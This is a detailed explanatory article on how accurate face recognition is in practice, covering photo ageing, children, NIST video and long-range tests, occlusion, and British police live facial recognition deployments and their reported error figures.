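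That figure is for software that is now obsolete. A follow-up from the same university, *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging*, fitted multilevel models to scores from two commercial systems and recommended repeating such studies as the software improves. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025), from a German biometrics test centre, still found a gradual decline with every algorithm it tested, though its size varied a great deal. Scores also fluctuated more within a single day than between days, so over short periods ageing affects them less than other factors do.

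### Mugshots up to 18 years apart

The other main design sorts a very large number of image pairs by the time between them and counts the errors in each group. Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest mugshot of each of 3.07 million adults and searched with nearly 11 million later mugshots. The table gives miss rates at a threshold where one in 1,000 searches for people who were not enrolled returned a false match. The 2018 figures for Paravision, then called EverAI, come from NIST's 2019 report, and the others come from the March 2021 edition.

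| Years between photographs | Paravision, October 2018 | Paravision, February 2021 | NEC, October 2018 | NtechLab, version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 3.5% | 0.57% | 0.56% | 1.43% |
| 4–6 | 9.3% | 1.44% | 0.91% | 4.59% |
| 8–10 | 16.2% | 2.75% | 1.19% | 10.62% |
| 12–14 | 24.1% | 4.85% | 1.62% | 20.44% |
| 14–18 | 29.2% | 6.52% | 2.09% | 26.98% |

Every algorithm misses steadily more people as the gap between photographs grows, but the choice of algorithm matters more than the number of years. NEC's algorithm missed fewer people after 14 to 18 years than Paravision's 2018 version did within two years. Paravision's improvements between 2018 and 2021 offset about ten years of ageing. A buyer who tests with recent photographs could easily overlook these differences. NtechLab's algorithm, for example, ranked 17th for gaps of up to two years and 42nd for the longest gaps.

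These rates look much worse than "99% after six years" partly because the threshold is strict. With 3.07 million people in the gallery, one false alarm per 1,000 searches implies a false match rate of about 1 in 3 billion per comparison, if the comparisons are independent. Without a threshold, ageing adds few errors for the best software. Paravision's 2021 algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.19% of searches at gaps of up to two years, and in 0.30% at 14 to 18 years. A detective reading a list of candidates would hardly notice that increase, but an automatic system that applies the threshold would miss eleven times as many people.

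Grother and colleagues found that, for every algorithm they tested, 18 years of ageing raised the miss rate considerably more than enlarging the gallery to 12 million people did.

NIST has since added separate rankings for long gaps between photographs. One covers border photographs taken at least 10 years apart, and the other covers mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. In February 2023 the Chinese company CloudWalk led the border ranking and NEC led the mugshot ranking, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

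### Ten years or more at the border

For his June 2026 talk, Grother used photographs of air travellers arriving in the United States. The gallery held 1.6 million people, balanced by sex and age group. He ran 3.8 million searches with pictures taken 10 to 15 years later, balanced by sex, age group and elapsed time. Without this balancing, some time gaps might include more young or old people than others, and a difference between age groups could be mistaken for an effect of elapsed time.

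Misses by a Panasonic algorithm from August 2023 rose only slowly as the gap between photographs grew from 10 to 15 years. The person's age at enrolment mattered more. Recognition was most accurate for people enrolled between the ages of about 30 and 60, and much worse for teenagers. A Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier. Men were otherwise easier to recognise than women. Grother also reported results for algorithms from NEC and Idemia and concluded that some algorithms were much better than others.

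### Children

Most studies that follow children are small and test verification. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017) used 3,682 images of 919 children aged 2 to 18 and compared each child's later photographs with the first. According to its fitted trends, 99% of the children could be matched to their first photograph for 2 to 2.5 years, depending on the software, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. In the adult study, the same success rate lasted about six years.

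Even the two-year figure may be too high. In the same child study, only 90.18% of genuine pairs matched after one year, at a looser false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the fitted trends smooth out much of the variation between individual photographs. That variation causes failed matches in practice, so the direct count is the better guide to how a system would perform.

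*Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024) extended the gap between photographs to eight years and grouped children by their age at enrolment, to see whether ageing from 5 to 10 reduces accuracy more than ageing from 10 to 15. Accuracy fell as the gap grew, with a sharp drop after six years. Few children remained for the longest gaps, so those estimates have wide margins of error.

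The youngest children are by far the hardest to match. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026) compared pictures from a first session with those from six later sessions over two years. Even at the first follow-up, the best of four academic networks matched only 47.55% of pairs of pictures of the same child, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

A search would miss more of the children than these verification tests did, because it needs a much stricter threshold. However, the academic networks may be weaker than the best commercial ones, so a leading supplier could probably get better results from the same pictures.

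### Separating age from identity

Developers have tried to train networks to ignore age. One method splits the network's output into two parts, trains one to predict who the person is and the other to predict how old they are, and penalises any correlation between them. The software then compares faces using only the identity part. In another version, the length of the template's arrow represents age and its direction represents identity. Matching uses only the angle between two arrows, so a change in length has no effect on the score.

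Both methods need many pictures of the same people at different ages, which are scarce. According to slides from Michigan State University (2017), the well-known research set FG-NET contains 82 people, and the much larger MORPH had only about 300 people with at least five images taken over at least five years. *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data* (2026) tries to make up for the shortage with generated training images. Generated faces can teach a network how children typically grow, but a photograph of a four-year-old gives limited information about the shape of that child's jaw at 20.

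### Taking a new photograph

A simpler remedy is to replace the old photograph. NIST wrote in 2019 that taking new photographs on a schedule, as when passports are renewed, was the only way to mitigate the effects of ageing. Identity documents usually expire after 5 to 10 years, and the Michigan State University slides argue that recognition performance should inform the choice of period. Based on the figures for Paravision's 2021 algorithm, renewing after about five years instead of nine would roughly halve the misses at the end of the document's life. Five years is still too long for young children.

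An operator could also update the gallery automatically by saving the latest picture that matched. Grother and colleagues warn that if a system controlling access to a building did this, a false match would replace the rightful person's photograph with the impostor's, and from then on the system would admit the impostor with a high score.

### Who is in the tests

A mugshot test of ageing can include only people who have been arrested more than once. Grother and colleagues describe a gallery of 1.6 million people in which 80.1% had only one photograph, so most people who are arrested are left out of any estimate of ageing. The test of gaps up to 18 years averaged almost four searches per person, which gives extra weight to people with many arrests. NIST notes that drug use can speed up facial ageing. If repeat offenders use more drugs than other people, the test overstates how fast an ordinary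 face changes.

A sample of frequent air travellers is probably biased the other way, because they have been healthy and rich enough to fly to the United States at least twice over ten years or more. Balancing the sample by age and sex doesn't correct for health or wealth.

The mugshots date from 2002 to 2017, so every pair more than 14 years apart includes one of the oldest pictures in the collection. Some of what looks like ageing could therefore be the difference between an early digital camera and a later one. Weight changes, illness, injury and cosmetic surgery can also alter a face over the years. A scientist measuring the rate of ageing has to separate these causes, but an operator who only wants to know whether an old photograph will work doesn't, since they all affect real searches.

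The results suggest that the groups differ in more than elapsed time. Without a threshold, Paravision's 2021 algorithm missed 0.49% of people after 12 to 14 years but only 0.30% after 14 to 18. Faces don't become more like their old photographs as more years pass, so the last group must have been easier to recognise for some other reason.

A multilevel model avoids part of this problem by comparing each person with themselves, but it can't separate ageing from weight gain if both happened over the same ten years. Controlled photography helps more. The children in the 2026 synthetic-data study, mostly aged 4 to 14, sat for the same kind of high-resolution camera every six months, facing forwards with a natural expression. That rules out most effects of equipment and pose, but the longest gap between photographs was only about three years.

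### Old custody photographs

Police can't ask a wanted person to come in for a new picture, so a watchlist may contain custody photographs of very different ages. A single miss rate for the whole list doesn't show how the rate varies with the age of the photograph. With Paravision's 2018 algorithm, a force that tested only recent photographs would have measured a miss rate of 3.5%, but the algorithm would have missed people whose photographs were 13 years old about a quarter of the time. Live trials with a Blue Watchlist also measure almost no ageing if the police staff on it have just been photographed.

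The mugshot figures don't apply directly to street cameras. A watchlist is far smaller than a gallery of 3 million, so the system can use a looser threshold and still match faces that have aged more. But a passer-by's turned or shadowed face is already a weaker match to the stored photograph, so less ageing is needed to push it below the threshold. With poor cameras, the second effect probably outweighs the first, though neither mugshot nor border tests measure it.

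Old photographs also change who is at risk of a false alert. *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (2019) found that the software rates two different people as more alike, on average, when they are the same age in their photographs. If a wanted man is 45 but his custody photograph shows him at 25, the strangers most likely to be mistaken for him are men in their twenties. An officer can rule out many of them by checking the wanted man's date of birth.

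### Childhood pictures that name adults

The Clearview result suggests that ageing gives little protection to someone who doesn't want to be found. A miss rate of 15.5% to 22.3% would be unacceptable for a passport gate, but the search still found roughly four out of five people from a photograph taken in their early teens, in a gallery of 1.6 million. Those were border photographs, and school or holiday photographs would probably give a higher miss rate. Ageing protects adults even less. One of Grother's searches for his own portrait succeeded across a gap of 17 years.

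For younger children, the evidence covers gaps of at most eight years. It doesn't show whether a picture of a four-year-old would identify the same person at 25, but the results for toddlers suggest that a direct match would usually fail.

However, an archive may not need a direct match if it holds a picture from every year of a childhood, because software can link each picture to the next across a gap of only a year. At the 90.18% success rate from the 2017 child study, a chain of ten links would hold about 36% of the time, assuming the links succeed or fail independently. Several pictures per year would improve the odds, but false matches in a large gallery would lead some chains to the wrong person. Often the chain is unnecessary because a parent has already put the whole series in one album under the child's name. Software can then use the most recent picture in the album for the match,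 and better software can search the same album again years later.

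## Tests with people who are not posing for the camera

People at a kiosk, border desk or custody suite know that a camera is taking their picture. On a station concourse, most people ignore the cameras, and their faces are small, moving and often turned away or hidden behind somebody else. NIST tests face recognition software on such scenes in its Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE). It has run the test twice, with algorithms that companies submitted in December 2015 and in 2024. Between the two rounds, the lowest miss rate on a concourse fell from 35% to 5% when searching a gallery of 48,000 people.

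### How NIST scores a video

Most of the test footage shows actors walking past fixed cameras. Ten professional cameras filmed 50 actors crossing a concourse, and 11 consumer cameras filmed 50 in a sports arena. A mix of professional and older cameras filmed 80 actors in a public space. Webcams filmed 250 actors at a self-boarding gate and 375 at a luggage rack. The rest of the footage is television news clips of about 500 celebrities.

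*Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) describes the people in the videos as mostly oblivious to the cameras. But the actors presumably knew they were taking part in something, so they may not have behaved quite like commuters.

In most scenes the software searches for each face in a gallery of portrait-style photographs. The gallery ranges from 480 people for the sports arena to 48,000 for the concourse and the boarding gate. The news clips are harder because the gallery pictures are as uncontrolled as the images being searched for.

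The algorithm has to find each face, follow it from frame to frame and choose which pictures to search with. It may also sharpen frames or combine several into one template. NIST scores only the final result, so an algorithm can lose track of someone without penalty if one of its searches still identifies them.

In 2024 NIST limited algorithms to 1.5 seconds of computing time per person per frame on one processor core, without graphics chips. At 25 frames a second, an algorithm that used all of that time would need nearly 40 cores for each face in view to keep up with live video. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the same software could process video of a crowd in real time.

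### From 2015 to 2024

Hom and colleagues give the lowest miss rate of any algorithm in each scene.

| Scene | Gallery | Footage | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 minutes | 1 | 9% | under 0.5% |
| Luggage rack | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 1 | 45% | under 0.5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 hours | 10 | 26% | 1% |
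| Sports arena | 480 | 133 hours | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 hours | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 12 hours | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The fourth column makes the scenes hard to compare. NIST couldn't calculate a false positive identification rate for the older footage because nobody knew how many people were in it. Instead, it set the threshold in each scene to produce a fixed number of false positives. If those counts cover all the footage, the concourse had one false positive in almost five hours of video, the public space one an hour, the sports arena one every 40 minutes and the news clips one every seven minutes.

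The concourse result is more impressive than the sports arena's, despite its higher miss rate, because the gallery was a hundred times as large and false positives were about a seventh as common.

Comparing the 2015 and 2024 results within one scene is safer because the footage, the gallery size and the permitted false positives are the same, so the improvement comes from the software. Newer cameras might lower the miss rates further.

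The tests involve few people. Five per cent of 50 actors would be two and a half people, so NIST must be counting appearances instead of individuals. Two actors with unusually difficult faces could account for most of the misses on the concourse. A buyer also gets only one algorithm, and the best one may differ from scene to scene.

Eleven developers submitted 31 algorithms to the 2024 round, down from 16 developers and 36 algorithms in 2015. NEC, Idemia and ROC took part, but CloudWalk, a Chinese company that led one of NIST's rankings for old photographs in 2023, did not. The table may therefore not include the best software.

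The detailed results are overdue. NIST's official web page, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), gave early 2025 as the latest date for a public report. In April 2025 Hom and colleagues expected it between April and September of that year. In May 2026 the page still had no link to a full report. The figures in the table come from a conference presentation, which rounds them to the nearest percentage point and gives no margins of error.

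### Getting people to face the camera

Some misses happen because the camera never gets a usable picture. Grother, Quinn and Ngan give the examples of people looking at their phones or walking behind someone taller. They concluded in 2017 that recognition essentially works only when the camera has a clear view of a fairly frontal face. The best software now works on faces turned much further from the camera, as the tests with profile photographs showed, but it still needs a clear view.

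An operator can make recognition more likely by choosing where to put the camera. At a doorway or a boarding gate, people walk through a narrow space and mostly look the same way. In one of the 2015 scenes, a passenger loading bridge, a video screen attracted people's attention. When someone glances at such a screen, a nearby camera captures a frontal picture without the person agreeing to pose or even knowing it is there.

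The same people can be easy or hard to recognise depending on the building. With galleries of the same size, the 2015 algorithms missed 9% of people at the boarding gate and 35% on the concourse. Part of that gap may come from the thresholds, because there were many more false positives per hour at the gate.

### Why tiny faces match strangers

In Grother's example, a face image of 32 by 24 pixels got a high similarity score against a stranger, although we might expect an image with so little detail to match nobody.

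One reason is that an ordinary network produces a template for any picture, however poor, and has no output that means "too blurred to tell". *Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (2019) gives the extreme case of two copies of the same image, which always have identical templates and so match perfectly, even if they contain no face.

Enlarging small pictures adds to the problem. Many networks use input pictures of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 pixels. A 32 by 24 picture has 768, so the software has to fill in more than nine-tenths of the input by interpolation. This can't restore the lost detail, which includes much of what distinguishes one person from another.

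Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, took 10,000 face photographs, damaged a tenth of them with blur, low resolution, rotation or covering, and grouped the templates of all the photographs by similarity. They found a single group of unrecognisable faces, more than a hundred times as large as any other group. They had expected the templates of ruined pictures to stay far apart when the pictures showed very different people.

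Deng and colleagues mixed different kinds of damage, so the pictures did not simply look alike. They suspect that the differences between faces are so fine that heavy damage changes a template more than a change of identity does.

This clustering explains two kinds of error. Bad pictures of different people can match each other because their templates lie in the same region. A bad picture and a good picture of the same person can fail to match because the damage has moved the bad picture's template far from the good one's.

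The quality of the gallery therefore affects which error is more likely. Clean custody photographs lie far from the cluster, so a blurred image of a passer-by should usually produce a miss. A watchlist that includes poor CCTV stills is more likely to produce false matches, because the blurred image may resemble a blurred still. Good gallery photographs don't completely remove the risk of a false match. In Grother's example, the second picture was 142 by 142 pixels, far larger than the first.

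### When the right person falls down the list

A poor probe image can also mislead an investigator even when no stranger scores especially high. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) took the most recent photograph of each person in a public research set, blurred or shrank it, and searched for a match among clean older photographs. They used three open-source networks and counted how often a stranger outscored the right person.

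With good pictures this rarely happened. Once the damage passed a certain point, the number of wrong names at the top of the list rose sharply. Bhatta and colleagues call these errors false positive identifications. Under the definitions used for NIST's tests they are misses, because the right person was in the gallery but did not come first. Whichever term is used, a detective who trusts the top result would have the wrong person.

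A strict threshold would suppress many of the wrong names, but it would suppress right ones too, because damage to the picture also lowers the score for the right person. Another remedy is to detect hopeless pictures before comparing them. Deng and colleagues calculate a recognisability score from the angle θ between a picture's template and the centre of the unrecognisable cluster:

e = 1 − cos θ

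A template close to the centre has a score near zero. If the score is below a limit of 0.60, the software answers "unsure". This reduced errors by 58% on a public verification test at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. For safety, the researchers treated every "unsure" as a non-match, so some of the remaining errors are true matches that the software marked "unsure".

The score also helps with video, where a simple average of the templates from all frames lets blurred frames pull the result towards the cluster. Giving more weight to recognisable frames cut verification errors by 24% at the same false match rate.

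### Hundreds of metres away

A long lens can make a distant face large enough to recognise, but the air in between distorts the image. Temperature differences keep the air moving, and the moving air bends light by constantly changing amounts, so parts of the face shift and blur.

Even so, recognition was possible at 300 metres in NIST's 2024 long-range tests, but much less accurate at 650 metres. The people in those tests cooperated, and NIST set the threshold so that 1% of searches for people outside the gallery of 48,000 wrongly returned a match.

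That threshold is loose for watching a crowd. If 50,000 people passed the camera in a day, the system would produce about 500 false alerts. A stricter threshold would reduce them but shorten the distance at which the system worked. People in the crowd would also be walking around and looking elsewhere, which makes recognition harder.

### The BRIAR programme

Intelligence agencies want to identify people from far away, from rooftops and from drones, including people whose faces are barely visible. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, runs a programme for this purpose called Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR). IARPA also helped pay for FIVE 2024.

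*Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (Aykac, Brogan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, prepared the tests. Researchers first recorded each participant indoors, from all sides and from up to 50 degrees above. They also filmed the participants walking and using their phones. Outdoors, the same people stood, followed marked paths and wandered freely, whatever the weather. Cameras recorded them from close range, from 100 to 1,000 metres away, and from up to three drones.

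Participants changed clothes between the gallery recordings and the outdoor probes, so software could not identify them by their clothing. But because each person took part for only one day, the tests include no ageing, weight change or injury, and the reference pictures are much more recent than those on most police watchlists.

Oak Ridge divided the clips into two groups. In the "face included" group, the head is at least 20 pixels high and the face is visible at some point. A face counts as visible even if the head is turned up to 110 degrees from the camera, which is past a full profile. In the "face restricted" group, the face is covered, too small or out of sight.

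Aykac and colleagues tested five research systems that could use the face, body shape and gait (how a person walks). On footage shot from more than 250 metres away with cameras poorly set up for recognition, most systems did better with the body alone than with the face alone. Combining the sources worked better still.

### FarSight

*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, one of the systems developed under BRIAR. The software first finds and follows each person in the video. It tries to undo the effects of turbulence on the face, then computes separate templates for face, gait and body shape. Another network estimates the quality of the evidence from each source and weights the scores accordingly, so the system relies more on the body when the face is blurred.

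Liu and colleagues tested FarSight on 1,619 video tracks of 424 people, filmed from long range, from raised cameras or from drones. The gallery contained those people and 675 others. The table gives miss rates at a threshold where 1% of searches for people outside the gallery returned a match.

| System | Face included | Face restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier FarSight, all evidence | 79.2% | 91.1% |
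| New FarSight, face only | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| New FarSight, gait only | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| New FarSight, body shape only | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| New FarSight, all evidence | 44.9% | 69.3% |

Despite this large gain, FarSight used as an automatic alarm still missed nearly half of the people whose faces were visible and more than two-thirds of the rest. It did much better at producing a shortlist. The right person was among the top 20 candidates in 95.5% of searches with the face included and 91.0% with the face restricted. An analyst could check 20 candidates, but it is much easier to produce a correct shortlist from a gallery of this size than from a city's population.

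The gallery was also unusually detailed, with 99,007 still pictures, about 90 per person, and more than 12,000 video tracks. Police who have only one custody photograph of a suspect can't search for that person by gait, because a photograph of a face doesn't show how someone walks.

Correcting for turbulence helped only slightly, reducing the miss rate from 52.4% to 49.9% in a separate test with faces alone. When an earlier version was applied to every video, the correct person was slightly less likely to appear in the top 20, so Liu and colleagues added a classifier that skips videos where correction is unlikely to help. Any such correction may also add false details, including some that match another person.

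NIST also tested FarSight in FIVE, which covers faces but not bodies or gait. FarSight missed 32% of people at the 1% setting, while another BRIAR team's system missed 54% and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. FarSight's 32% is well below the 57.1% in the table, probably because the galleries differed. Liu and colleagues note that galleries of the kind NIST used include sharp, mugshot-like pictures and often give better results. FarSight outperformed the commercial systems partly because the BRIAR teams could train on footage collected for the programme.

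### Sunglasses and masks

Covering part of a face hides some of the features that recognition software uses, just as turning it does. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by digitally adding dark glasses to about 15,000 photographs of 1,262 people. Nothing else in the pictures changed, so any loss of accuracy came from the glasses.

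The glasses harmed recognition about as much as strong blur did, or as shrinking the face to 37 by 37 pixels. Glasses and blur together, a common combination in CCTV pictures, were considerably worse than either alone. But on sharp frontal pictures, the scores for the right person mostly stayed above those for strangers. This fits Grother's demonstration, in which a photograph of him in sunglasses still brought up his portrait from among 12 million others.

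Real glasses probably impair face recognition more than digitally added ones. In a smaller set of photographs with both, Tian and colleagues found lower scores for the real glasses, perhaps because of reflections.

Developers can recover some of the accuracy lost to sunglasses. When Tian and colleagues added digital sunglasses to the gallery photographs as well, they regained about 38% of it without retraining the network. Training on more pictures of people in sunglasses also greatly reduced errors. A covering that defeats today's software may therefore work less well against later versions, which investigators can also run on old recordings.

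Masks hide the nose, mouth and jaw, so the software relies mainly on the eyes and forehead. With less detail, it can make more false matches as well as miss more true ones. Apple warns that the chance of a false match with Face ID is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13, and rises further when people use it with a mask. NIST evaluates masked faces separately because results for uncovered faces don't apply to them.

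### People who hide on purpose

The 5% miss rate on the concourse applies only to people who are not trying to avoid recognition, because neither video evaluation measured how well evasion works or whether software can detect it.

People generally evade face recognition by making their face look less like their earlier photograph or by hiding it from the camera. Grother, Quinn and Ngan wrote that this can be completely effective, but the person has to know when cameras are present or keep up the effort continuously. Grother told a reporter that people who deliberately obscure their faces are the hardest to identify, according to MeriTalk's *NIST's FIVE Report Reveals Complex Factors Behind Facial Recognition Technology*.

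This matters most for watchlists of people who know the police want them. They have more reason to hide than the actors in NIST's videos, so the miss rate for them is probably higher. Grother, Quinn and Ngan point out that bank robbers have covered their faces since CCTV arrived, and they advise buyers to consider how easily people could evade a system before installing it. They suggest that in some places the likelihood of evasion may be a reason not to use face recognition at all.

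The BRIAR results suggest that hiding only the face may not be enough to avoid recognition. In the face-restricted clips, FarSight found about 31% of people at the 1% false-alarm setting. It relied on recent, detailed recordings of their bodies and movements, which few organisations have for the people they are looking for.

### Five looks at the same person

A person whom one camera misses may pass another a minute later. Suppose that a system misses a wanted person with probability m each time it gets a look, and that the looks are independent. The probability that it misses the person on all n looks is

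mⁿ

If a mediocre system missed a person 20% of the time, the chance of missing that person in all five looks would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 0.03%, so it would find practically everybody.

False alarms also accumulate. If each look at a stranger produces a false alarm with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n looks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table uses a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per look.

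| Looks | Wanted people missed every time | Strangers who trigger at least one alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.5% |

If 50,000 strangers pass through a station and cameras get five looks at each, the system raises about 250 false alerts instead of 50.

The 0.03% figure holds only if misses at different cameras are independent, which depends on why the system missed the person. A turned head is often temporary. Someone who looks at a shop window while passing the first camera may face the second one directly, so a miss at the first does little to predict the result at the second.

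An outdated reference photograph is different because it affects the comparison at every camera. If the system misses a man because his custody picture shows him 15 years younger, it will probably miss him at the next camera too.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a tenth of the people on a watchlist have such old photographs that the system misses them on 90% of looks. It misses the others on about 12%, so the average is still 20%. After five looks, the system has found almost everyone in the second group but still misses 59% of the first. That leaves 5.9% of the whole watchlist unfound, nearly 200 times the share that the simple calculation predicts. Newer photographs would fix the cause, while more cameras would help only slowly.

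Whenever some people are consistently harder to recognise than others, the average of mⁿ across people is higher than the average miss rate raised to the power n. An operator who knows only the average miss rate will therefore overestimate how much repeated looks help.

A person's head can also stay turned or lowered from one image to the next. Ten video frames from the same half-second show nearly the same pose, so they don't count as ten independent views of the face. Someone reading a phone all the way through a station keeps their head down at every camera. Cameras at different heights and facing different ways give more independent views than extra frames from one position.

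Operators can instead use repeated looks to reduce false alarms. Suppose a system alerts only after two of the five looks match the same person on the watchlist. With the rates in the table and independent errors, it would miss about 0.7% of wanted people and raise an alert for fewer than one stranger in 100,000.

But false matches also repeat. A commuter who closely resembles someone on the watchlist may match that person at every camera on every journey. The two-match rule gives him little protection, and an officer who sees five matches in a row may treat them as five separate pieces of evidence when they all come from the same resemblance.

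## What police trials and street deployments have recorded

British police forces publish tables of the faces scanned, alerts and arrests in their live facial recognition deployments. The tables don't count wanted people who walked past undetected. Only tests with planted volunteers, whose faces are put on a "Blue Watchlist", measure these misses.

### Planting known people in a crowd

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, ran such a test in 2023 for the Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police. *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026), a newsletter article about police cameras in Cambridge, reports that the Home Office puts the chance of correctly identifying someone on a watchlist at 89%, which means the system missed about one wanted person in nine.

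The hit rate covers only people whose faces the system had a chance to compare. Norfolk Constabulary defines it as the rate of successful recognition when people on the watchlist pass through the zone of recognition. A wanted man who crosses the road before reaching the zone doesn't count as a miss. In an invented example, if a fifth of the wanted people in a street stayed outside the zone, a system with an 89% hit rate would find about 71% of all the wanted people there (0.8 × 0.89).

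The hit rate also depends on the threshold. The Met uses at least 0.6, and typically 0.64, according to *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025). A hit rate measured at 0.6 would overstate the hit rate of a camera running at 0.64, because some wanted people score between the two. Police forces choose the threshold themselves, and Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars* notes that no law tells them which threshold or software to use.

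A force needs many volunteers to check its own hit rate. Measuring a miss rate of about 11% to within three percentage points takes roughly 400 passes through the zone, if each pass is an independent trial. Ten officers walking past 40 times each would not be enough, because the result would mostly depend on how easy those ten faces are to recognise.

### A year of deployments in London

The Met usually runs face recognition from a van that carries the cameras and computers. Between September 2024 and September 2025 it carried out 203 deployments and scanned more than three million faces. The system raised 2,077 alerts, of which the Met counted ten as false. Officers spoke to six of the ten people for under five minutes each and did not stop the other four, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Eight of the ten were Black,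 the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported.

The Met made 962 arrests in these deployments, so more than half of the correct alerts did not end in an arrest. A correct alert can end without one because watchlists also include people whom police want to check but have no immediate reason to arrest. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, correct alerts led officers to stop 30 registered sex offenders, and they found three in breach of their conditions.

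Jacques breaks the arrests down into 549 of people wanted by the courts, 347 of people wanted by the Met and 85 for breaches of conditions. These add up to 981, 19 more than the total, perhaps because some people fell into two categories. Big Brother Watch (2025), a group that campaigns against live facial recognition, disputed the Met's account of the same report and denied that the force was using the cameras to find serious wanted criminals. The three categories can't settle that dispute, because someone "wanted by the courts" may have missed a hearing for a minor offence or for a rape.

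In a later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police reported 12 false alerts among more than three million faces "last year". That probably means the calendar year 2025, which would explain why the number differs from the earlier figure of ten.

### Ten false alerts instead of 500

The Met recorded ten false alerts among three million faces. NPL's upper limit of one false alert per 6,000 passers-by, for a watchlist of 10,000 images, would allow about 500.

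Part of the gap may come from the way forces count faces. If the software loses track of a pedestrian and starts again, it may count one person twice, which makes the false alert rate look lower. Surrey Police's *LIVE FACIAL RECOGNITION*, a register of 17 deployments, lists 67,642 faces in Guildford in five and a half hours on 13 December 2025, or more than three a second. A deployment there the following April recorded 11,643 faces in four and a half hours. The first date was a Saturday shortly before Christmas, so the crowd may have been that large, but the register doesn't show whether people were counted more than once.

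The stricter threshold is probably the main reason for the Met's low false alert rate. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.64 could remove most false matches, but the system would also miss more wanted people. The low rate is therefore a reason to suspect that the Met's cameras find fewer than 89% of the wanted people who pass, if NPL measured that figure at 0.6. Finding out the actual share would require another test with planted volunteers at 0.64.

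### Fixed cameras in Croydon

In October 2025 the Met began using 15 fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. They hung on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of North End, the main shopping street. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) called this the country's first permanent deployment.

The cameras were permanent, but officers switched on face recognition only when colleagues were on the street to respond to alerts. Staff watched the video feeds from elsewhere. In the first three months the Met ran 13 deployments and made 103 arrests, one every 34 minutes of operation. That comes to about 58 hours, or four and a half hours per deployment. If later sessions were equally long, the system was active for less than 3% of the six-month pilot.

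By the end of March 2026, the Met had run 24 operations and made 173 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. More than 470,000 people had walked past, and the system had raised one false alert. Officers briefly stopped the person it flagged, then let them go.

One false alert is too few to give a precise rate. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, almost five times the recorded one, a run of 470,000 people would still produce at most one false alert about 5% of the time. The 470,000 were also not all different people. A shopper who passed on ten operating days presumably counts ten times, and if she looks like nobody on the watchlist, her tenth pass adds little evidence about how the system treats people who aren't on it.

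Arrests fell from about eight per operation in the first three months to about six in the next three. Wanted people may have learnt to avoid the street, or police may already have caught those who shopped there most often. With so few operations, the fall could also be due to chance. The Met links 61% of the offences behind the arrests to Croydon.

In June 2026 the Met announced that it would introduce fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by December and planned to speed up the rollout across London from 2027. It intends to move cameras as crime patterns change. New West End Company, which represents businesses in the area, said it was working with the police to explore funding. Central London would be a different test from Croydon because its crowds include many more visitors. If a smaller share of the people passing the cameras were wanted, a larger share of alerts would be false.

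### Deciding that an alert was correct

An alert is recorded as false only if somebody decides that it was. The surest way to find out is to stop the person and check their identity, but officers don't stop everyone the system flags.

NPL also evaluated the Corsight AI system that Essex Police use. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) gives the results of 22 deployments: more than 353,000 faces, 173 positive alerts, 143 interventions by officers, 57 arrests and no false positives. The threshold was 55, on a different scale from the Met's 0.64, so the two numbers do not show which setting is stricter.

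Officers intervened after only 143 of the 173 alerts. The other 30, about 17%, apparently counted as correct although nobody had stopped the person. An operator may have compared the two pictures and found them obviously the same, or the person may have disappeared into the crowd. But if four of those 30 alerts were for the wrong person, 2.3% of all alerts were false instead of none.

An outside observer who accepted an alert as correct only after an identity check could therefore confirm at most 83% of these alerts, while the police reported that all of them were right. Both figures could be honest, because the observer would count unresolved alerts as unproven and the police would count them as correct unless something showed otherwise. The gap becomes much wider if the observer also divides errors by the number of alerts and the police divide them by the number of faces scanned.

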